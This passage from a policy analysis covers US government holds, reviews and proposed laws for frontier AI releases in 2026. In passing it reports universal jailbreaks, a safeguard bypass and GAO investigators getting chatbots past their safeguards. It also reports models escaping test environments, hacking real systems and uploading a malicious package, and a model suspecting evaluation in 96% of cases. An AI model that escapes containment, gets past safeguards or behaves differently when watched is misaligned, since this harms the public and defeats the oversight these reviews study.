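Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's measurements, the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

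Tom's Hardware described the repair as a single safety filter tuned to one technique. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It said it would quickly report significant new ways around its safeguards and set aside computing power for government research. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to the stronger safeguards and closer cooperation.

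Commerce's public explanation was much shorter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not say in the post what test the model had passed.

CAISI, part of the same department, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". (Techopedia also credits CAISI with the 99% figure, but Anthropic presented it as its own.) If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its view would seem to count against the order, but only Anthropic's paraphrase of that view is public.

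It is unclear whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before the release. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that "the US government", UK AISI and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before the launch, but it did not name the American agency. On 30 June it said that CAISI had tested the earlier safeguards, but did not say when. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI and had dealt with it during the ten weeks up to 30 June, so a test before the release seems likely. Either way, the order followed a report from another company, not any known finding by a government tester.

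The new classifier meets the standard for changed conduct because Anthropic altered its design, and it did so during a government hold. Whether the change made the public safer depends on who was right about the bypass. If Anthropic was right, programmers now get more refusals and the classifier adds very little protection.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

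OpenAI opened the preview two days later. The company wrote publicly that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. The company went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

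CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

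That is legally correct, since nobody had sent OpenAI an order, but it fits less well with Altman's memo. Techopedia also repeats a report that Lutnick called Altman to warn against a public release without approval. If this second-hand report is true, OpenAI had about as much choice as Sarepta had when the FDA asked it to stop shipping Elevidys.

OpenAI published a safety report, which it calls a system card, at the start of the preview and another at the public launch. The summary in the launch report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, says that OpenAI was taking "a more conservative approach" and that the cyber safeguards on its best model, Sol, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The summary in the earlier report, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), does not include this point.

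This suggests that OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview but does not prove it, because the comparison is with older models, not the preview version. One measure hardly changed between the two reports. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 81.6% of a set of deliberately difficult cyber cases in June and 80.6% in July.

The July report also describes several rounds of attacks by UK AISI. In every round, the testers found universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on many different dangerous requests. They often needed only hours, and the model seemed to lose none of its hacking ability. They had help that a real attacker would lack, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback on what its classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak. It released the models although UK AISI expected further testing to find similar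 ones.

Four private testing companies had started work on 3 June and continued for more than a month. OpenAI says that before the public launch it dealt with everything they found, so the delay may have given it time for some of that work. The contents page of the July report lists no section on CAISI's tests, and OpenAI doesn't attribute any of the changes it describes in the report to those tests.

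| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | An export-control letter | A request from two White House offices |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Time held back | 18 days | 13 days |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then some US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
| Known weakness | A bypass that Anthropic called narrow and Commerce treated as a security threat | Universal jailbreaks found by UK AISI |
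| Known changes | A new classifier and promises of closer cooperation | Repairs for reported jailbreaks, and probably stricter blocking |
| What CAISI checked | The old and new safeguards | The models, with no published results |

### What the holds cost and what they bought

The decision rule from the first section helps to explain Anthropic's quick repair. In an invented example, the two models earn $10 million a day. A new classifier would cost $5 million to train, and its false alarms would drive away another $45 million of business, so C is $50 million. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new adds perhaps $10 million to liability and reputational damage. Because that is less than C, a developer left alone would not repair the fault.

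Once the government has taken the model down, p is 1 and R grows every day. A developer should make the repair immediately if it expects to stay offline for more than five days without it. Over 18 days offline, the developer would lose $180 million.

Eighteen days is a surprisingly long time if the repair was clearly worth making. Anthropic had to review Amazon's evidence, train the classifier and have it tested. It also had to find out what would satisfy the government, because no published rule specified that. A known standard would probably have shortened the hold, and Anthropic might have been able to meet it before the launch.

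OpenAI had to decide whether to accept a certain short delay or risk a longer one. Assume that it would otherwise have launched publicly on 26 June, and that each lost day costs the same. Waiting 13 days is then cheaper than defying the request if

13 < p × T

where p is the chance that defiance brings an order and T is the number of days the order would last. If OpenAI expected another 18-day hold, p would have to exceed 72%. If it feared a hold of 60 days, 22% would be enough. OpenAI could not know T, and its 20 partners could use the models during the wait, which lowered the cost of waiting. It also had good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials who would deal with its next model.

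The export-control letter therefore probably affected both companies, although Commerce sent it to only Anthropic. Two weeks after Anthropic's best models became unavailable overnight, OpenAI had to take a request from the White House seriously. It might have refused the same request in May, so the two cases are not independent evidence.

Both episodes are strong evidence that the government could delay a release, which advisory testing had not visibly done in the previous three years. According to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, OpenAI postponed its launch over the government's concerns. The episodes are weaker evidence that a hold improves safety, because Anthropic said it would continue refining its classifiers in any case, and OpenAI was already repairing faults that outside testers had reported.

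The repairs were also fairly easy, because both developers could change a classifier without retraining the model. A fault in the model that took six months to remove, or a developer willing to fight in court, would be a much harder test of the government's leverage. Withdrawing a model would achieve little if its developer had already published the weights for anyone to download.

### Objections to the holds, and the government's reasons

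Anthropic mainly objected to the standard, arguing that no developer can make safeguards perfectly resistant to attack and that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". The release of GPT-5.6 supports that argument. Commerce withdrew Fable 5 over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, and four weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 although UK AISI had found broader weaknesses in it in every round of testing.

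The difference may have been justified, since a weaker safeguard may be acceptable on a less dangerous model. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself, while Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than almost any human expert. But the government published no criteria that would show whether it had reasoned this way, so the next developer could not predict what would be acceptable.

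After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Going by Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first point. The scale would give officials and companies a shared vocabulary, but a developer that drafts a scale for rating its own faults has an interest in making it lenient.

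Anthropic also had little chance to contest the decision before it took effect. A drug company that the FDA turns down gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing, whereas Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence and had to act the same evening. The 2018 export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company that sues needs narrower grounds.

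Just Security reported speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, and noted that the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. It also contrasted the order with the administration's previous "hands off" approach to AI exports. The later request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion, since it shows that officials were worried about more than one company's models. Some suspicion remains because OpenAI received a request and kept 20 customers, while Anthropic received an order and initially lost all its customers for Fable 5. Timing could explain some of that difference. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so officials could ask OpenAI to wait, whereas Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people.

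The government had stronger reasons than its public statements suggested. Three days after one of the world's most capable hacking models went on general sale, the government had a report from a major technology company about a way around the model's safeguards. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, foreign intelligence services could have used it while the government and Anthropic argued. A mistaken hold costs a company money and denies defenders a useful tool, but it can be reversed in a few weeks, while the damage from a successful attack on a bank or power grid often cannot. With GPT-5.6, the government was still building its review framework and wanted to test the models' security before a wider release.

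This is a good argument for some emergency power to delay a release, but a weaker one for using that power through secret letters. Just Security suggested that Commerce might have no other option unless the government considered broader safety rules for AI. In its 12 June protest, Anthropic similarly wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in statute.

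## August to December 2026: an unpublished voluntary framework and delays chosen by developers

The White House finished its voluntary review framework by the deadline in President Trump's June order but had not published it by early December. During the autumn, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, then dropped the request. Six companies also agreed that autumn to hire outside auditors. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, apparently without any government asking it to.

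### The framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete, but it did not release the text, explain how it would score models or give a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Before a model reaches the wider public, the tests measure how well it can hack, and developers may decline them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

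Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

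Two weeks later Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director said it would withhold all 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of them.

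| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged discussions |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

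The messages are the best evidence of how the review works. The earliest are from 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, which fits Sam Altman's account that officials were approving access customer by customer. Officials were therefore approving partners about five weeks before the framework was finished.

In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models early, which developers had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can make a customer wait for the launch, even if the developer would have served it earlier, without blocking the launch itself.

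Allen's claim that the government set up the process without any legal authority is too strong. The June order told agencies to design the framework, and a government needs little authority to examine a model that a developer offers it. It would need more to stop a developer from choosing its own early customers. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority is the May draft, which predates both the signed order and the framework.

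### How secrecy affects developers

A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it has not seen. Developers that take part in the reviews may have received the framework privately, but the government has not named them, and a company still deciding whether to take part has little information to base that decision on.

In an invented example, a developer could add a further safeguard for $30 million. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the government's standard requires it. If the standard does require it and the developer leaves it out, the developer expects to lose $40 million through a delayed launch. While the standard is secret, leaving out the safeguard has an expected cost of

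0.5 × $40 million = $20 million

so the developer leaves it out. If the government published a standard that required the safeguard, the expected cost would rise to the full $40 million and the developer would add it.

Secrecy can have the opposite effect when the developer has more to lose. If the expected loss were $100 million, the developer would add the safeguard even if the secret standard did not require it. Some people would welcome the extra caution, but users would be worse off if the safeguard also blocked harmless requests.

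A developer also avoids any public reaction to a bad result if the result is kept secret. Drug companies usually kept the FDA's reasons for rejecting a drug secret too, but they couldn't sell the drug without its approval. An AI developer can release a model without approval, so a bad result that stays private puts little pressure on it unless it fears that another part of the government will step in.

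The government has a reasonable case for withholding some of this. Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the answers. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential for a similar reason. But officials could protect the test questions and still publish how long a review lasts, who decides and what counts as a serious failure. They said none of the 60 pages could be released separately. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding them by 6 November.

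### Washington tests before London

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

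A senior US official gave Politico a simpler reason, "they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But UK AISI had already run several rounds of attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards before that model's public launch in July. If the policy already existed then, it must have governed who tested first and still left UK AISI time to test before launch.

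Both companies seem to have complied. Kelly reports that UK AISI was not going to receive the September models, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model; the first was Mythos 5.1. Neither company answered Kelly's request for comment, so it is unclear whether either objected or had planned to give UK AISI access.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and in December UK AISI published results from a pre-release version in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The British test therefore did not conflict with the September request, which the White House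 had withdrawn about a month before the model came out.

In that test, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better during it than it would with customers, so a good result is less reassuring. Drug and aircraft regulators do not have this problem with the products they test, although companies can mislead them. Giving a regulator the power to block release would not solve the problem, because the regulator would rely on the same tests.

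The September episode also shows that a tester that relies on goodwill has little protection, since a request with no legal force was enough to interrupt its access. After the June hold, two American companies had good reason to worry more about offending the US government than the British government.

### CAISI and the White House

CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News carried on 8 November. ABC News noted in its version of the story that the centre also had no permanent leader.

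The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

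Kratsios and Cairncross lead the offices that asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June. Cairncross's office also asked developers to withhold the September models from Britain, and it approved early partners from customer lists that developers sent it.

This arrangement could make CAISI's findings more influential. A developer might ignore a report from a small centre in the Commerce Department, but take it seriously if it went straight to officials who had held back another company's model. In the rule from the first section, the arrangement raises p, the chance of a hold.

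But the tests may become less trustworthy, because officials who already want a model released, or want to punish its developer, could put pressure on the people measuring its dangers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which advises the FAA, is independent of it and publishes its reports. CAISI now has neither safeguard. No one has shown that the White House changed a CAISI result, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the results are unpublished.

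### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

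Because the commitments are voluntary, the accord gives nobody legal power to stop a release. An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the company, which then decides what to do, much as it does after a government test. Auditors are also due to start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have to choose their own standards.

Audits could still change how developers behave. An auditor who works with a company all year can find problems long before a launch, when they are easier to fix. The size of the effect will depend on who sees the findings. Investors can act on a financial auditor's opinion because the law makes listed companies publish it. If the AI audits stay private, outsiders won't be able to act on them, just as they can't act on unpublished government tests.

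On 9 October the administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times, which described Trump's position on binding requirements as apparently shifting. Because developers file these reports after an incident, the reports give testers better information about the next model but do not delay the release of the current one.

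### The GAO tests public chatbots

In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the results of a test in which federal investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks. The chatbots' safeguards failed to stop the investigators, as Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

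The companies behind all four had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026, but the agreements had not produced safeguards that would reliably stop a determined investigator using a public product. The GAO's evidence is useful because, unlike most of the organisations that have described how well testing works, the GAO does not sell AI or run the testing programme.

It is weaker evidence about any particular government test. CAISI may have found the same gaps and told the developers, or it may have spent its time on other dangers. The August framework covers hacking, so it might not have picked up these failures. A detailed plan also may not give an attacker much more than a library or search engine would. Judging the added danger would require comparing people using the chatbots with people who had only ordinary sources.

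None of the chatbots automatically came off the market when the safeguards failed, although the June bypass of Fable 5, which involved a different danger, had led to a hold.

### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that proposed AI legislation and described steps the company had taken on its own. These steps included three separate delays, which some news reports confused with one another.

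| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Training of its next model | From November to January, at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers fell short of the standard needed for more capable models |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

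Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, report that Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training. Gangwar specifies pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead applies the delay to the model's release. The pause in releases is a separate measure, which Eadicicco (2026) covers in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

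Amodei said no particular security incident had led to the training delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

Government testing probably had little direct influence on the six-week delay. The model did not yet exist, so testers could not have found faults in it, although tests of earlier models might have shown Anthropic which problems to work on. Amodei did not cite a government finding among his reasons for the delay.

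Governments are more likely to have influenced the pause in releases, because CAISI and UK AISI have repeatedly found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. Amodei wrote that "we found" the classifiers inadequate, which suggests an internal judgement but does not rule out the use of outside evidence. The June hold may also have contributed, since it gave Anthropic good reason not to launch a stronger model with classifiers it already considered too weak.

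The training delay and the pause both count as changes in conduct by the standard used here. The pause is the clearer case because Amodei says it delayed some launches. But the evidence that advisory testing caused either is weak.

### Why a company might choose to wait

Anthropic was in a good position to wait. Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies' claims about themselves, argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown helps the leader stay ahead, particularly if its rivals agree to slow down too.

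Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Nolan also points to growing criticism from AI safety advocates, whom Anthropic had once counted as its closest allies. The delay might win back some of their support.

Amodei openly acknowledges some of these benefits. In the essay, he writes that job candidates choose Anthropic for its safety practices, and that rivals then copy those practices to compete for staff. If that is right, easier recruitment offsets part of what a company loses by delaying a release, and one company's delay could influence others, which Amodei says is the aim.

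Legal risk had also grown. Over the summer, models from several developers escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Gangwar mentions that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. After such incidents, a company that released a stronger model with safeguards it knew were inadequate would have trouble persuading a court that it had been careful. As a listed company, Anthropic could also face shareholder claims if its public statements about safety proved misleading.

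Conviction may still have played a large part. Amodei has worked on AI risks since 2016, and the delays could hurt Anthropic considerably if competitors do not follow. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants much stronger precautions, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it harms the company in the short term, and sometimes does not. That seems fair, given that the company restricted Mythos Preview in April but released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to UK AISI.

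Other developers may find it harder to wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that a market leader and a challenger each have a new model with the same fault. Each expects $300 million of liability and reputational damage if it releases the model without a six-week repair. The leader would lose $5 million a day by waiting, because most customers would keep using its current model. The challenger would lose $10 million a day, because it needs the new model to win customers.

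| Invented case | Cost of waiting 42 days | Expected cost of releasing now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, advisory testing | $210m | $300m | Waits |
| Challenger, advisory testing | $420m | $300m | Releases |
| Challenger, 30% chance of a hold costing $500m | $420m | $450m | Waits |

We therefore can't predict much about what the challenger will do from the leader's decision to wait. In this example, the challenger waits only when there is a real chance that the government will hold the model back.

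Outsiders also cannot easily check a delay in training, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture the same kind of access as its employees, according to Johnson, and they may be able to confirm the dates. The decision in January will be more informative than the announcement. If Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its safeguards and postpones training again while rivals release stronger models, the delay will cost it much more, so commercial advantage will be a less convincing explanation.

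## Proposals for a legal power to block AI releases, and whether the drug and aircraft models fit

Anthropic can end its delays at any time, and its competitors do not have to copy them. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and members of Congress proposed laws that would require testing of frontier models. Some of the proposals would let the government stop a release, but none had become law by early December. Amodei has compared the law he wants to aircraft certification, while others have called for an FDA for AI. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined how well such comparisons hold.

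### Whether a regulator could approve a model

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because the regulator can define the product, identify the company responsible for it, and punish anyone who sells a drug without approval. It also works because tests can measure the main risks and companies can't easily hide their development or trials. They doubted that frontier AI met these conditions in 2024 but thought it might later.

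A drug company tests the same molecule it later sells. An AI developer can change a model at any time by training it further, connecting it to new tools or adjusting its safeguards, and customers can change it too. Any of these changes may make the model more dangerous. Developers also release new models often. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic alone introduced Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

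The law would have to specify which changes need a new approval. Requiring one for every change would have prevented OpenAI from repairing ChatGPT Agent within a day of learning about its flaws. But if small changes were always exempt, a developer could turn an approved model into a dangerous one in stages. The FAA has a similar problem with new versions of old aircraft, although aircraft change much more slowly than AI models. FAA engineers lost track of MCAS when Boeing extended it during a single certification.

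Measuring the risk is harder still. Drug reviewers know to check for liver damage because many medicines strain the liver, and a trial includes enough patients to estimate how often the damage occurs. If a side effect affects a fraction r of patients, the chance that none of the n patients in a trial has it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. If none of 3,000 patients has the side effect, reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000.

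Nobody can estimate the risk of an epidemic by releasing a model 3,000 times and counting how many releases lead to one. The FAA can't test an airliner for a billion flight hours either, but its engineers can estimate the risk of failure by combining the measured failure rates of parts. A model's safeguards fail differently from aircraft parts, because attackers look for the weakest point and share it once they find it. A thousand failed attacks therefore show little about whether a more skilled attacker would succeed.

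Carpenter and Ezell compare attacks by AI testers to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. People test for the dangers they have already imagined, a limitation that thalidomide's reviewers shared. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a model might behave well in testing but differently in use, and UK AISI's results for Mythos 5.2 have since made this concern more pressing.

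The AI Now Institute replies that an approval regime creates the evidence it needs. Drug companies began routinely running controlled trials once they could not sell a drug without them. Carpenter and Ezell partly agree. They describe the FDA's standards developing alongside pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, but add that much of this science came from outside the agency. A veto can make companies pay for tests without guaranteeing that anyone knows how to design good ones.

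A regulator could decide whether to allow a release without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts substitute measures such as tumour size. An AI regulator could similarly require a model's safeguards to withstand, say, 200 hours of attempts by a skilled team to get past them. Developers would know the standard and could test their models against it in advance.

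The substitute measure could turn out to be a poor guide, as happened with Makena. The required level would also be contentious. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours, so a strict version of this standard would have kept that model off the market. Regulators might reasonably allow weaker safeguards on less capable models, but they would have to publish how the requirement varies with capability.

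AI development is also easier to hide than drug development. A drug trial involves hospitals, outside doctors and a notice to the FDA, whereas an AI developer can train and test a model on computers that only its own staff can see. It can also use the model internally to write software or help design the next model, months before any launch. A law that applied only to public release would not cover this training, testing or internal use.

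Carpenter and Ezell see one advantage for regulators in the fact that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that cloud providers could notice it. Supervision would still need many more people. They note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. CAISI had about 30 staff in all.

Finally, refusing approval protects the public less if someone can steal the product. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but a refused model still exists as a file of weights that a thief could copy and use immediately. An approval system would therefore need security rules that apply well before release.

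Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules and learning from them, much as American drug law went from policing labels in 1906 to requiring approval in 1962. They admit that this approach is risky because the worst harms from AI might come first and be hard to reverse. Congress strengthened drug law after elixir sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people. If it waited for a similar disaster involving a biological weapon made with AI, far more people could die.

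### A licence to train

*Certified Safe* tries to solve several of these problems by starting the review before the model exists. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeded a large threshold of computation, and would work as follows:

1. The developer describes the model, its training timetable and how it expects the model's abilities to grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures and then authorises training.
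2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" stating how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

This is a full approval regime because the developer must prove its case and cannot release the model until the regulator agrees. The regulator would know about a dangerous model months before launch and could check early that nobody could easily steal it. It could also raise problems while the developer could still change the training, as the FDA does when it meets with a company before phase 3 trials.

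*Certified Safe* acknowledges several unsolved problems. A developer might use a model internally without permission. The computation threshold might catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Someone would also have to write a complete list of requirements and design reliable experiments for them, which is the measurement problem again. The report's three urgent recommendations are to improve the tests, start defining when a model is ready for release, and get better at tracking large-scale computing.

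The scheme therefore sets out a workable sequence of decisions but no standard for making the last one. The missing standard would matter less for the authorisation to train, because inspectors can already check a company's security without predicting what its model will do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

On 2 June, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary review, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. The law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

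Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that the government should block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards, and cited the FAA as an example to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposal went further than Trump's order by making tests compulsory. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline two days after the company asked for such a law, though none was in place.

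Anthropic's framework (2026) sets out several enforcement options that lawmakers could combine. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Independent evaluators would then publish reviews of the developers' work, and a government agency could act on certain failures.

Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a court order to stop a model.

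| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI before release, and certified private assessors periodically | The developer, with regular reviews by an independent evaluator | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody | A government agency, or a court at its request | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
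| Grounds for stopping it | None | Missing reports, a poor or rushed evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Burden of proof | On nobody | On the developer to supply reports, and on the agency to show a violation | On Commerce |
| Deadline | Fixed by law, at a length Congress would choose | Risk reports at least every six months | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing |
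| Default on silence | The developer may release | The developer may release | The developer may release |
| Power after release | Reviews of substantially changed versions | Fines, a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases limits on models in use | The court can also restrict use |

None of the three is an approval regime, because under each a developer can release a model if the government does nothing. Amodei's comparison to the FAA is therefore misleading about the framework. Boeing has to wait for a type certificate, but Anthropic could release a model without permission unless an agency or court had intervened.

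### Publicity and a deadline

OpenAI's plan would still change the developer's incentives, because the findings would become public. In the first section's invented example, a published report raised the expected cost of releasing a faulty model from $25 million to $80 million, more than the $60 million cost of fixing it.

The deadline weakens this effect. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty, much as drug companies could under the 1938 Act. Let q be the developer's estimate of the chance that CAISI finishes and the findings come out. It then repairs the model if

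(q × $80 million) + ((1 − q) × $25 million) > $60 million

which requires q to be above about 64%. A developer that expected CAISI to miss half its deadlines would leave the fault in place.

CAISI would need more people to avoid this. If five developers each released six models a year, and a team of ten took 20 business days to review each one, the reviews would take 600 team days a year. That would keep nearly three teams busy all year, or almost all of CAISI's staff of about 30. These numbers are only illustrative, but the obstacle seems to be a modest budget. After 1992 the FDA largely solved a similar problem by charging companies fees.

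OpenAI also proposes banning federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would give the government a limited power to refuse systems as a customer, which would matter most to developers who want government contracts.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's blueprint for describing how federal law would replace state AI laws in much more detail than how anyone would measure the risks, set thresholds or qualify assessors. The criticism is fair because developers would get relief from state rules as soon as the law passed, while the federal tests might take years to work well. OpenAI answers that CAISI should take on new duties only as it gains the staff and money to perform them. Congress could address both concerns by leaving state laws in force until CAISI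 was ready.

### How Anthropic's framework would work

The agency in Anthropic's framework could act on four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

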